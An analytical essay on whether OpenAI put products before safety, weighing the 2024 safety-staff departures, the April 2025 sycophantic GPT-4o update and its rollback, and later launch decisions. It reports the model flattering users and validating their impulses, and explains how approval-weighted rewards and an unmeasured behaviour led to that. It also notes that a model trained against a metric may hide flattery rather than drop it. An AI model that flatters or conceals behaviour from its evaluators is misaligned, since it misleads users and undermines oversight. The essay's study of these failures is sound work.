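# ChatGPT harm lawsuits and the GPT-4o sycophancy rollback as evidence on whether OpenAI put products before safety

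## The May 2024 warning and what would count as confirming it

OpenAI is the San Francisco company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT. Its founders started it in 2015 as a non-profit to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) for everyone's benefit. AGI means AI systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. The company has since reorganised so that investors could put in tens of billions of dollars. On 13 May 2024 it launched GPT-4o, which works with text, sound and video and became the main model in ChatGPT. Four days later Jan Leike, who had led the company's research on keeping future AI under human control, wrote on X that at OpenAI "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Several other people who left around that time made similar statements. Here, "the warning" means these statements, mainly Leike's.

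Two developments in 2025 gave people a reason to revisit the warning. OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, then withdrew it and admitted mistakes. Researchers call this fault sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate users at the expense of accuracy or the users' own interests. The same year, families began suing OpenAI over deaths. Some of their complaints allege that OpenAI rushed the testing of GPT-4o and that the launch drove safety staff away. OpenAI disputes the claims.

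It is hard to tell from this evidence whether Leike was right. He was writing about OpenAI's priorities over several years, and mostly about AI that does not exist yet, while the later evidence mostly concerns how one product talked to people. A company could neglect its long-range research and still test its chatbot carefully, or do the reverse. OpenAI also updated GPT-4o several times in ChatGPT, and the versions behaved differently, so a fault in a 2025 version is not necessarily one that testers missed in May 2024.

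The two subjects overlap somewhat. Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, pointed out that some of the most effective ways of controlling today's language models came from researchers whose main worry was AGI. Losing those researchers could plausibly hurt present products as well, but that is an inference Leike did not make.

### What Leike wrote

Leike ran OpenAI's Superalignment team with Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the company's chief scientist. Alignment is the work of getting an AI system to do what its makers intend, and "super" referred to systems more capable than the people supervising them. OpenAI created the team in July 2023 and, according to *OpenAI's leadership shakeup continues* (Hetzner, 2024), pledged 20% of its existing computing resources to the problem, aiming to solve it in four years. The pledge was large, because computing power is an AI company's main expense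 and researchers cannot run large experiments without it. It was also easier to check than most corporate promises about safety.

In his thread of 17 May 2024, Leike wrote that he had joined OpenAI because he thought it would be the best place in the world to do this research, but that he had disagreed with its leaders about "core priorities for quite some time", until they reached a breaking point. He thought the company should spend much more of its effort preparing for the next generations of models, including work on security, monitoring, preparedness for dangerous capabilities, robustness against people who try to break a system's safeguards, alignment, and effects on society. He doubted that OpenAI was on course to get these right.

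He then made his one concrete complaint about resources, writing that for the past few months his team had been "sailing against the wind" and was sometimes "struggling for compute". The line about shiny products came later, directly after a remark that building machines smarter than humans is inherently dangerous. According to *Ex-OpenAI leader* (2024), he also wrote that OpenAI "must become a safety-first AGI company". In his parting words to staff, he asked them to "feel the AGI" and to "ship" the cultural change the company needed (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety*).

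He does not mention GPT-4o in the thread, which he posted four days after its launch, nor does he mention a test that someone cut short, a launch date, or an injured user. His concerns about monitoring and effects on society do apply to present products, so it would be wrong to say that he cared only about the distant future. Still, a reader of the thread who knew nothing of 2025 would expect trouble with a much more powerful system, perhaps not for years, rather than a flattering chatbot.

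### How OpenAI replied

Sam Altman, the chief executive, answered the same day. Silicon UK's *Former OpenAI Executive Raises Safety Concerns* (2024) reproduced his post, in which he was "very sad to see him leave" and agreed with Leike that "we have a lot more to do; we are committed to doing it". The post reads like a mild concession, but a chief executive could have written it whether or not the company took safety seriously.

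On 18 May, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, issued a longer statement, which Neowin's *Sam Altman and Greg Brockman issue response to Jan Leike's safety concerns* printed in full. They argued that OpenAI had raised awareness of AGI's risks and had called for international governance before that was popular. They said its teams had done a great deal of work to release GPT-4 safely and had kept improving the model's behaviour with lessons from its use. They also pointed to the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI had adopted the year before to organise its work on the risks of stronger models.

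Most important for what came later, Altman and Brockman said they were not sure when they would reach their safety bar for releases, and that "it's ok if that pushes out release timelines". Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024) took this as their answer to the charge of rushing products to market. In context, it was a promise about future systems that would use tools and act on a user's behalf. They did not explain how OpenAI had chosen the release date for GPT-4o. They also did not mention computing power or the 20% pledge, the most specific issue Leike had raised.

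Axios described OpenAI's strategy as getting the technology into many people's hands so that they could get used to it and quickly expose its flaws, on the theory that this was the best way to reach a safe future. Someone who holds that theory sees a quick release as part of the safety work, so evidence that OpenAI moved fast will not by itself settle much of the disagreement between Leike and Altman. It would help to know whether OpenAI did what its own theory required, such as watching for flaws after release and acting on them.

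### Who left, when, and for what stated reason

Leike was one of many, and the dates matter because people often tell the departures of 2024 as a single walkout over GPT-4o.

- **15 February.** William Saunders, who managed a team of four within the alignment group, resigned. Posting as William S on the forum LessWrong, he gave the date and his work history and no reason. He supplied one in September, when he told a US Senate subcommittee that he had "lost faith" that OpenAI by itself would make responsible decisions about AGI. The text is in Saunders (2024), in *Written Testimony of William Saunders*.
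- **April.** Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, quit after "losing confidence that it would behave responsibly around the time of AGI", in words that Gizmodo took from his LessWrong page.
- **13 May.** OpenAI launched GPT-4o.
- **14 May.** Gretchen Krueger resigned. As Business Insider reported, she made the decision independently, a few hours before she heard about Sutskever and Leike. She shared their concerns and added others, among them accountability, documentation, policy enforcement and the care with which OpenAI used its own technology.
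- **14 May.** Sutskever announced his exit. He was leaving for a project that was "very personally meaningful" to him, as Moon (2024) quoted him, and he was confident that OpenAI would build AGI that was safe and beneficial.
- **14 to 17 May.** Leike posted "I resigned" on the Tuesday, worked his last day on the Thursday and published his reasons on the Friday. OpenAI confirmed that Friday that it had disbanded Superalignment and was moving its members into other research groups.
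- **August.** John Schulman, a co-founder who had taken over the alignment work after Leike, moved to Anthropic, the rival that Leike had also joined, as Fortune (2024) reported. He wrote to colleagues that he wanted hands-on technical work on alignment. He was not leaving for lack of support, he added, and the company's leaders had been very committed to investing in the field.
- **October.** Miles Brundage, the senior adviser on readiness for AGI, left, and OpenAI broke up his team too. Meyer (2024), in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*, covered the exit. Brundage wanted fewer constraints and more freedom to publish. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading laboratory was ready for AGI, and then, in a passage that Obsolete's *End of an Era* reproduced, that he did not think OpenAI's leaders would find this controversial.

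Steven Adler, whose work included leading safety research for product launches, announced in January 2025 that he had also left. Fortune (2025) quoted him on the industry as a whole. He was "pretty terrified by the pace of AI development" and feared that even a lab with good intentions would face rivals who cut corners.

Saunders and Kokotajlo both left before GPT-4o launched, Saunders by about three months, so the launch cannot have caused their departures. Going by the dates, it could have caused those of Krueger, Sutskever and Leike, who all went public within days of it. But Leike described a long-standing disagreement, and none of the three named GPT-4o as a reason, so the timing is only suggestive.

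Sutskever gave no safety reason for leaving and praised the company. He has since given sworn testimony about his time there. Schulman denied that safety was a reason for his departure. His statement probably deserves more attention than it usually gets, because he had taken over Leike's area of work and could see whether the company supported it. But departing founders tend to be polite, and Schulman may have received support in the summer that Leike had not received in the spring. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom Hetzner listed among the departures, is a different case, because OpenAI reportedly fired him for leaking information.

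Former employees' silence is a poor guide here anyway, because even those with grave concerns might have said nothing under the terms of their exit agreements. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI's exit agreement forbade former employees from ever criticising the company or acknowledging that the agreement existed. People who refused to sign, or who broke the terms, could lose equity they had already earned, which for many was worth millions of dollars. Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, but he conceded that the provision should never have been in the documents and wrote that he was "genuinely embarrassed". *Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resign from OpenAI*, a chronology on LessWrong, records both the report and the apology.

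The best-known figure for the departures comes from Kokotajlo, who told Goldman that of about 30 people who had worked on AGI safety, about 16 remained by August. He described the rest as "sort of individually giving up". He made the count from outside the company, four months after he left, and told her that he could not speak to the reasoning behind every resignation. He also acknowledged that some of the remaining staff had moved to teams where they could do similar work. An OpenAI spokesperson responded that the company was proud of its record of "providing the most capable and safest AI systems".

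Commentators read the same facts in opposite ways. A Lawfare article argued that the best explanation for the end of Superalignment was that OpenAI no longer took catastrophic risk seriously. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* placed it in a pattern familiar from Meta and Google, where executives lose interest in a safety team, commercial incentives take over and the team loses its funding. Axios thought it at least as likely that the departures were "the last gasp of dissent" over a strategy of speed. That reading is easy to believe because people on the losing side of a fight tend to leave, and in November 2023 Sutskever and other board members fired Altman, but staff and investors brought him back.

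Whether moving staff away from Superalignment counts as neglecting safety depends on how seriously one takes the risks of AGI. Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun, all prominent AI researchers, held that worries about AGI were overhyped, as Goldman noted. On their view, a company that does this has stopped funding a speculative project. Leike would answer that the work has to be done before the systems exist. ChatGPT's behavior in 2025 doesn't settle this disagreement.

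### Four claims

"Backseat to shiny products" is a metaphor that almost any bad news about OpenAI can seem to confirm, so testing it requires breaking it into claims that could turn out false.

The resources claim is that OpenAI kept safety work short of computing power and staff. Leike comes closest to stating this one outright. Saunders repeated it to the Senate, saying that Superalignment's leaders and many key researchers resigned "after struggling to get the resources they needed". According to the LessWrong chronology, someone on the team told TechCrunch that OpenAI often denied the team's requests for computing power. If the claim is true, OpenAI's internal records should show that the team's share of computing power was well below the pace needed to reach the promised 20%, and that refusals coincided with product work. If it is false, they should show something near the promised share,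 or a shortage that affected every research group alike. A general shortage is a serious possibility, since nearly everyone at an AI company wants more computing power than they get. The end of the team is consistent with either case, because OpenAI said the work would continue elsewhere.

The schedule claim is that launch dates fixed how much safety testing OpenAI did. Leike's word "processes" may include this, but he did not say so explicitly. Saunders more directly told the senators that OpenAI had pioneered parts of the testing for dangerous capabilities but had also "repeatedly prioritized deployment over rigor". Windows Central reported that he also complained on a podcast that OpenAI's priorities when it released things were "more like a product company". He had left OpenAI by February, so neither remark is a first-hand account of GPT-4o, whose testing other insiders have described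 to reporters.

If the schedule claim is true, we would expect managers to have set launch dates for more than one model before testers knew how long they needed, and to have kept those dates when testing overran. If it is false, at least some launches should have moved because of what a test found. A short testing period is weak evidence either way, because a modest update to a familiar model needs less work and better tools make the same work faster. A refusal to give testers extra time they asked for would be much stronger evidence for the claim.

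The override claim goes further, and would be the most damaging to OpenAI if proved. It is that people inside the company knew of specific safety concerns and OpenAI set them aside in order to launch. Leike reported losing an argument about priorities, but he did not report that anyone chose to ship a known defect. Confirming the claim would take a document or testimony showing that someone raised a particular concern before the launch with a person who could have stopped it, and that OpenAI then went ahead without a fix. If the claim is false, the concerns should turn out to have been raised only afterwards, resolved, or too general to act on.

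The override claim is especially prone to hindsight bias. At a large company, someone will have doubts about nearly every launch, and after something goes wrong, that person's message looks like a warning that managers ignored. A fair assessment would compare it with messages sent before launches where nothing went wrong, but those rarely become public.

The harm claim is that users were injured as a result. It came from people other than Leike, chiefly the families who sued in 2025. Leike's warning about danger to all of humanity concerned machines smarter than humans. For the harm claim to be true, GPT-4o's behaviour must have caused the injuries, and OpenAI's priorities must have caused that behaviour. In that case, one would expect more injuries than similar people suffer without the product, and some skipped or shortened safety work that led to the replies in question. If the claim is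 false, the injuries might still have happened during long conversations with ChatGPT, because so many people use it, including many who are already in distress.

The harm claim can be true or false whether or not the other three are true, because a careful company can release a product that hurts someone and a careless one can avoid harm by luck. A death, however terrible, is therefore weak evidence about how OpenAI ran its launches until someone connects the two.

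### How much a piece of evidence should move anyone

The useful question about any document or testimony is how much more likely it would be to exist if the claim were true than if it were false. That ratio, which statisticians call the likelihood ratio, multiplies the odds one held before:

odds after = odds before × (probability of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ probability of the evidence if the claim is false)

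Suppose a reader starts at even odds, or 50%, on the schedule claim. An insider's account that is three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false raises the odds to 3 to 1, or 75%. A second account of the same strength, from an insider with separate knowledge, raises them to 9 to 1, or 90%.

If the second account only repeats the first, as when a complaint cites a newspaper's interview with an insider, a reader who multiplies the odds by three for each account arrives at 90% when the evidence supports only 75%. This mistake is easy to make because press reports and lawsuits about OpenAI often quote one another.

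Evidence that is about equally likely whether or not a claim is true has a likelihood ratio near one and should hardly change anyone's mind. For the resources claim, if we invent numbers and say that 90% of starved safety teams complain about computing power and 60% of fairly treated ones do too, a complaint has a ratio of 1.5 and raises a 50% probability to 60%. Leike's complaint is stronger evidence than that, because he made it publicly, at some personal sacrifice, about a team that had been publicly pledged resources.

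Sources can also partly overlap. Saunders worked in the group that Leike led, so the two were probably describing much the same refusals of computing power, and TechCrunch's unnamed team member may have been describing them too. Three such reports are stronger evidence than one, since each person could have contradicted the others, but much weaker than three independent ones. Krueger made her decision separately, so she is a more independent witness to a general loss of confidence, though she did not allege a shortage of computing power. Quoting Leike's thread in a complaint does not make it stronger evidence than it was on 17 May 2024.

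## OpenAI's own account of the sycophantic GPT-4o update

OpenAI published two accounts of the GPT-4o update that it withdrew in April 2025. They are strong evidence of the mistakes OpenAI admits, since it gains little by admitting mistakes it did not make. They are weaker evidence on everything else, because OpenAI chose which questions to answer, and employees speaking to reporters have since contradicted it on one important point.

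### The rollout and the rollback

OpenAI began sending the update to users on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished on Friday, when Altman announced on X that it had "improved both intelligence and personality". Complaints started at once. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), described a user who asked as a joke whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. Fortune described a screenshot in which someone claimed to feel like both a god and a prophet, and the chatbot called this "incredibly powerful".

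OpenAI's staff watched the feedback over the weekend and had concluded by Sunday 27 April that the model was not behaving as they wanted. Late that night they changed the system prompt (the standing instructions a chatbot receives before each conversation) because they could do that quickly. On Monday 28 April they began a full rollback to an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI first explained the update in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April. The company wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and that the model had drifted towards supportive but insincere replies. A much longer post, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), followed on 2 May. In it, the company acknowledged that the model had not only flattered users but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI connected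 this behaviour with risks to mental health and with emotional over-reliance. Willison (2025), in a blog note also titled *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, had found the first post "relatively thin". He compared the second to a good outage postmortem, the report that engineers write after a service fails.

OpenAI told users that they were back on a version with more balanced replies, a late-March version that staff called GG. Hill and Valentino-DeVries noted that GG was one of "the last couple of" updates that Altman had complained on X made the chatbot too sycophantic. They reported that OpenAI went back no further because it did not want to lose GG's gains in maths, science and coding. OpenAI has since partly confirmed this account in its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report on the model that replaced GPT-4o as the default that August. It wrote that it had also adjusted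 the system prompt for the version that stayed in use, though such adjustments have a more limited effect than changes in training. So the rollback removed the worst version but left users with one that OpenAI thought also needed some correction.

### How OpenAI trains an update

By May 2025 OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness. To make one, engineers start with a base model trained to predict text and fine-tune it on a broad set of good replies written by people or other models. They then use reinforcement learning, which scores the model's replies to prompts using a set of reward signals and makes higher-scoring replies more likely. OpenAI's signals cover whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the Model Spec (the company's published rules for how its models should behave), and whether users like it. The model's behaviour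 depends on which signals the engineers include and how heavily they weight each one.

For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's replies. This was reasonable to try, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people also tend to approve of replies that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that the new signal and the update's other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

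Invented numbers make the mechanism clearer. Suppose a user shows the model a weak business plan. A candid reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.3 on user approval, while a flattering reply scores 0.5 and 0.9. If approval carries a share *w* of the total weight, then:

candid reply = 0.8 × (1 − *w*) + 0.3 × *w* = 0.8 − 0.5*w*

flattering reply = 0.5 × (1 − *w*) + 0.9 × *w* = 0.5 + 0.4*w*

The two scores are equal when 0.9*w* = 0.3, so *w* = 1/3. With a fifth of the weight on approval, the candid reply scores higher, 0.70 to 0.58. Raising that weight to two fifths puts the flattering reply ahead, 0.66 to 0.60, though neither reply has changed. Because training repeats this comparison over many prompts, a modest change in the weights can turn a mostly candid model into a mostly flattering one.

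The example also helps explain how each change in the update could have looked beneficial when engineers tested it separately, as OpenAI reported. If two changes each move a fifth of the weight towards something that favours agreeable replies, either one alone leaves the candid reply ahead, but both together put the flattering reply ahead. OpenAI suspected that the memory feature, which lets ChatGPT draw on past conversations, worsened sycophancy in some cases, though it had no evidence that memory increased it broadly. It has not published the weights it actually used, so outsiders cannot tell how close earlier versions were to favouring flattering replies, or whether anyone could have predicted the shift.

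The thumbs signal may not have been OpenAI's first heavy use of user approval. ziyunli's *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google* reproduces passages from a Wall Street Journal report of the same name, which drew on interviews with people involved in the training. They said GPT-4o owed much of its appeal to data on which of two replies users preferred, which ChatGPT collected millions of times a day. Staff called the method "local user preference optimization", or LUPO. Prerelease versions that relied heavily on it showed little improvement on OpenAI's internal tests of science and reasoning. If that is right, OpenAI added the thumbs signal to a model it had already trained to please, and the April update looks less like an isolated mistake. However, this account comes second-hand from unnamed sources, and users may prefer a reply because it is better as well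 as because it is more agreeable.

### The review before launch

OpenAI runs several kinds of checks on a candidate model before releasing an update. Its 2 May post describes in unusual detail what the checks were and what staff learned from them in April.

- Offline evaluations. Staff run the model on fixed sets of questions about maths, coding, chat and personality, and treat the scores as a stand-in for how useful it will be. The April candidate generally did well, including on tests of behaviour.
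- Spot checks, or "vibe checks". Experienced model designers talk to the candidate at length to catch faults that the numbers miss. Some of them thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were worried about changes in its tone and style.
- Safety evaluations. OpenAI can block a launch over these, but it designed the blocking ones mostly for a malicious user who wants help doing harm. It also tests replies about suicide and health. It measured hallucination (confident false statements) and deception mainly to track progress, so a bad result there would not necessarily have stopped a launch. For frontier models and risky new products it adds tests for dangerous capabilities and red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make the model misbehave.
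- A/B test. A small share of users get the new version, and staff compare their thumbs ratings, their preferences between replies and their usage with everyone else's. These users seemed to like it.

OpenAI's launch process did not include a check for sycophancy, although the Model Spec already discouraged it. OpenAI's researchers were working on related problems, such as a model mirroring its users or users becoming emotionally dependent on a model, but that work was not part of the process.

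The A/B test was also a poor substitute, because engineers had trained the model partly to earn thumbs-up and then judged it partly by counting them. A more flattering model and a more useful one would both do well on such a test, so the good result should have done little to ease the testers' concern. The blocking safety tests had a different limitation. Sycophancy involves no malicious user for the model to refuse, since the person at risk is the one who asked the question and liked the reply.

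### The decision to launch

OpenAI says it had to decide whether to hold back the update over some testers' subjective doubts, even though the evaluations and A/B test looked good. It launched the update because of the positive signals from users, and now calls that "the wrong call". Willison summarized this as the company trusting its automated tests and A/B results over the testers' vibe checks.

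Hill and Valentino-DeVries reconstructed the same decision from interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, some of whom spoke with the company's approval and others anonymously. Engineers had made many versions of GPT-4o and narrowed them to a handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety. One version, later known as HH, stood out in the A/B test. Four employees said users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back to it daily. Then Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, ran its vibe check, and a member of that team said HH had felt off. It was too eager to keep conversations going and to praise the user in exaggerated language. Three employees said the team had opened a channel on Slack, the company's internal messaging service, to discuss the sycophancy.

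OpenAI wrote that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing, although the company had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o "for a while". Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the testers had identified the right problem and had a Slack channel for discussing it. Both accounts could be true if the Slack discussion took place outside the formal testing, or if staff opened the channel because of earlier versions as well. Hill and Valentino-DeVries place the channel before the launch in their narrative but do not date it. The messages would show what the team had asked for and who read it, and would be much better evidence than either account.

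Nick Turley, who came from Dropbox and Instacart and now runs ChatGPT, told the journalists that OpenAI had hired an audience-measurement firm in early 2023 to track how often people used the product. Some colleagues had objected because they did not see why it mattered. By April 2025, when Turley oversaw the update, the rate at which people returned daily or weekly had become an important measure. In its posts, OpenAI mentioned only "usage patterns" and wrote mostly about users liking the model.

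OpenAI spokesperson Hannah Wong told the journalists that the company wants to help users "thrive and reach their goals". She said it also pays attention to whether people return because that shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. But people return to flattering products as well as useful ones, and the return rate alone does not show which of the two qualities brought them back.

The investigation also contains the best-known evidence of a usage target, but that target came six months after the April launch and can't have influenced it. Four employees said Turley declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all staff in October 2025. He warned of the greatest competitive pressure the company had ever faced and wrote that the new, safer version of the chatbot was not connecting with users. An attached memo set a goal of 5% more daily active users by the end of the year. Hill and Valentino-DeVries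 reported no numerical target for spring 2025.

In March, the month before the update, Altman and other leaders received a stream of strange emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had, and Altman asked colleagues to look into them. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, said this had brought the behaviour to the company's attention. The same month, OpenAI and researchers at MIT published a study of heavy users, which gave OpenAI's safety researchers the idea of prompting people in very long sessions to take a break. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the safety researchers were unsure how hard to push the product team for it, and some colleagues thought the study too small and not rigorous enough. The idea made no progress for months.

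This evidence suggests that safety researchers at OpenAI had to persuade a product team that could refuse them, which is roughly what one would expect if Leike was right about the culture. But most companies work this way, and a small study is a legitimate reason to hesitate. The evidence also doesn't amount to a warning about HH, which did not exist when the first emails arrived.

### What OpenAI conceded and what it did not

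OpenAI conceded that it had given users' approval more weight than its own testers' doubts. It had no launch test for sycophancy, although its rules discouraged it, and it said its review of general behaviour was less robust and less formal than its review of other safety risks. It also admitted that it had not announced the update properly because it expected the change to be subtle.

OpenAI's account comes close to supporting the override claim. People raised a concern before the launch, and the decision-makers knew about it and went ahead without a fix. But the account doesn't include a specific concern about safety. It describes a vague unease among testers, raised by model designers rather than a safety team. If the employees have described the Slack channel correctly, it would supply the specific concern, but it would still not show that anyone at the time thought the flattery was dangerous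 as well as irritating.

OpenAI does not concede the claim about its schedule in the posts. It never explained how it chose 24 April or suggested that more time would have helped, and the journalists did not report that testers asked for an extension. Another month of the testing OpenAI describes might have produced the same result, because its evaluations could not detect the fault. A longer and more open discussion of the testers' doubts might have helped.

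The posts also contain no direct evidence on the resources claim, because OpenAI did not discuss computing power or staffing. On the harm claim, the company wrote that sycophantic replies can cause distress and raise concerns about mental health, but it did not say that this update had injured anyone.

### Wrong priorities or a missing test

Some critics see the episode as proof of bad priorities. A commentary in Psychiatric Times (2025) called "healthy engagement", the company's term for its aim, a deceptive euphemism, and argued that OpenAI released the update despite internal warnings because it would bring more people back each day. The commentary relies on the New York Times investigation, so it is not independent evidence, and it makes a stronger claim than the journalists did. They reported that HH did better on return rates and that performance metrics took priority, but not that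 anyone chose HH for that reason while believing it would harm people.

OpenAI says it failed to measure sycophancy, and several facts fit that explanation well. The offline scores were good, according to both accounts. The testers' unease was hard to weigh against numbers, and managers who stopped every launch that felt slightly off would release very little. Once the fault was obvious, the company reversed the update within days, although Altman had just praised it in public.

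But OpenAI decided what to measure, and it had several reasons to have a sycophancy test already. A researcher had identified the risk of "sycophant models" in 2021, and Anthropic, a rival, had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022. OpenAI's own rules discouraged the behaviour, and its staff had been discussing it in this model. Work on a test was under way by April but, as Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported, needed speeding up. The company had been measuring how often people came back since early 2023. If it had put a sycophancy test ahead of that measurement, it would probably have caught the fault before launch.

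That order is some evidence of OpenAI's priorities, but it supports a milder finding than the critics want. The Model Spec contains many rules, and OpenAI could not have had a test ready for each. Anthropic's research evaluation does not show that Anthropic would have blocked a launch over sycophancy. Before April 2025, many people in the industry regarded flattery as an annoyance. OpenAI wrote that even a year earlier it had not seen so many people use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. That may be true, but its staff had debated the emotional effects of chatbots since 2020, when the companion app Replika ran on its models.

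OpenAI's explanation is a postmortem, which engineers write to find a broken step in a process. They usually avoid questions of motive so that colleagues will speak freely. A postmortem therefore tends to end with a list of new tests whether or not the deeper problem was one of priorities. OpenAI's post would look much the same in either case, so it can only weakly support the company's explanation over the critics'.

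The April episode is also a fair test of OpenAI's theory that early release exposes flaws quickly, and the results were mixed. OpenAI noticed the problem within three days, but mainly because its most vocal users were mocking the chatbot in public. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found that the company was then monitoring conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for signs of psychological distress. Public complaints would not have revealed a user who liked the flattery and was privately coming to harm. By keeping GG, OpenAI also removed only the version people had complained about most.

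### Whether OpenAI kept its promises

In May 2025 OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour, such as hallucination, deception or a flawed personality, as reasons to block a launch, even when it could not measure them precisely and the A/B tests looked good. It also said it would give more weight to hands-on testing, add sycophancy tests to the launch process, sometimes run an opt-in trial first, and announce even subtle changes along with their known limitations. Outsiders can check whether OpenAI keeps some of these promises.

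OpenAI kept its promise about tests at first. For GPT-5, released on 7 August 2025, it scored replies for sycophancy during training and used the score as a reward signal to discourage it. On a fixed set of test messages, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 (lower is better), GPT-5's standard model 0.052 and its slower reasoning model 0.040. In early trials with real users, the standard model's replies were sycophantic 69% less often than GPT-4o's for free users and 75% less often for paying users.

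The main doubt about these figures is that a model trained against a measurement can learn to avoid only what the measurement detects. A sceptical LessWrong post, *GPT-5s Are Alive*, accepted that forcing flattery to be subtler was a large short-term improvement, but warned that users may then fail to notice it, which could be worse. OpenAI graded its own model here, so the numbers are best read as showing that blatant flattery declined. Independent researchers have also measured sycophancy, using their own methods.

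After that, sycophancy largely disappears from the public reports. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), published in May 2026 for ChatGPT's then default model, has no sycophancy test among its safety sections. The contents list of OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the August 2026 report on the models that replaced it, has none either. Both report on mental health, self-harm and emotional reliance instead. OpenAI introduced the emotional reliance test in its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* in October 2025, after consulting more than 170 mental health experts. These tests are arguably more important, since they address the dangers that make flattery a safety matter. But a model can praise a terrible business plan without making anyone emotionally dependent. OpenAI may still test for sycophancy internally, but the public can no longer track it from one model to the next.

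Tom's Guide's *Vous trouvez ChatGPT trop lèche-bottes ?* reported that on 29 October 2026 OpenAI updated GPT-6 Luna, the model behind free ChatGPT, to give shorter replies with less excessive flattery. The company was therefore still correcting the same tendency eighteen months after the rollback. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026), OpenAI published no sample conversations or comparative results showing that flattery had declined. It did publish results showing that the new version made more factual errors than the previous one on all six of OpenAI's measures. The new version also did worse on a test of mental health conversations, where the score fell from 51.73 to 48.68, with a standard error of about one point.

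OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* now list small adjustments to tone, such as a February 2026 change to GPT-5.2 Instant's response style. This is roughly what the company had promised on communication, and it is an improvement on April 2025, when OpenAI told users almost nothing.

### User approval after the rollback

When OpenAI launched GPT-5, it withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Users protested, and within days Altman said paying customers could keep the older model (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI had just published results from its own test showing that GPT-4o was nearly three times as sycophantic as GPT-5. It brought GPT-4o back for the people who liked it most, some of whom presumably liked the warmth that made it risky.

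There are decent arguments for that decision. Paying customers are mostly adults who asked for the model by name, a sudden withdrawal can upset people who have grown attached to a chatbot, and free users still moved to the less flattering model. In January, OpenAI (2026) explained that some subscribers needed more time to move their work over and that they preferred GPT-4o's style and warmth. It did not cite safety as a reason. In its May 2025 post, the company had said it was responsible for interpreting what users say they like, but here it appears to have mostly taken them at their word.

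On 14 October 2025 Altman wrote that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and could relax its restrictions. Users would be able to choose a friendlier personality, and adults would later be able to have erotic conversations. There was some evidence for his claim. OpenAI had updated its default model on 3 October, and in the addendum it reported 65% to 80% fewer replies that fell short of its standards in sensitive conversations. But OpenAI had run those tests itself, and it still planned to ask a newly formed council of outside experts how erotica might affect users' well-being. Turley's Code Orange came the same month, so the company was loosening its safeguards while telling staff that users were growing less fond of the safer chatbot.

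In December Altman sent staff a "code red" memo about competition from Google. In *Details Emerge on Sam Altman's Panic Sweats*, Tangermann relayed the Wall Street Journal's report that the memo called for "better use of user signals" and for first place on LM Arena, a leaderboard that ranks models by which of two replies people prefer. Tangermann took this to mean that OpenAI would pursue engagement even if it made the models more sycophantic. "Better use of user signals" is ambiguous, since a company that had learned from the April update would also want to use those signals better. Still, LM Arena's rankings are close to the kind of measurement that misled OpenAI before that update.

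OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, though business and education customers could use it inside customised chatbots until 3 April, according to the company's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. OpenAI said that its newer models offered the warmth and customisation users had wanted, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day. That would be around 800,000 people if the base is the 800 million weekly users that Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported a few months earlier. Again the company gave no safety reason, so the retirement is not evidence that OpenAI had come to see the model as dangerous.

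### Blocking a launch

OpenAI's strictest promise was to hold back a model over its behaviour even when live trials look good. Two decisions in late summer 2026 give conflicting evidence on whether it kept that promise.

In August, OpenAI released an updated GPT-5.6 Sol as the standard model for paying users. One of its tests simulates long conversations with a distressed user who pushes the model towards unsafe replies about self-harm. The previous model's replies complied with OpenAI's policy 96.7% of the time and the new model's 90.1%, so the rate of violations tripled. OpenAI reported the decline as statistically significant but still launched the model, because it had seen no increase in undesirable replies during trials with real users. It said it would investigate why the two results differed.

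This looks uncomfortably like April 2025, though some differences are in OpenAI's favour. It had the test, published the result, and looked for bad replies in the live trial instead of counting approvals. The test is deliberately hard, and every version before June had scored lower than the new model. But such conversations are rare in ordinary use, so a limited trial could easily miss an increase in bad replies. OpenAI had also promised to act on worrying signals even when the live results were fine.

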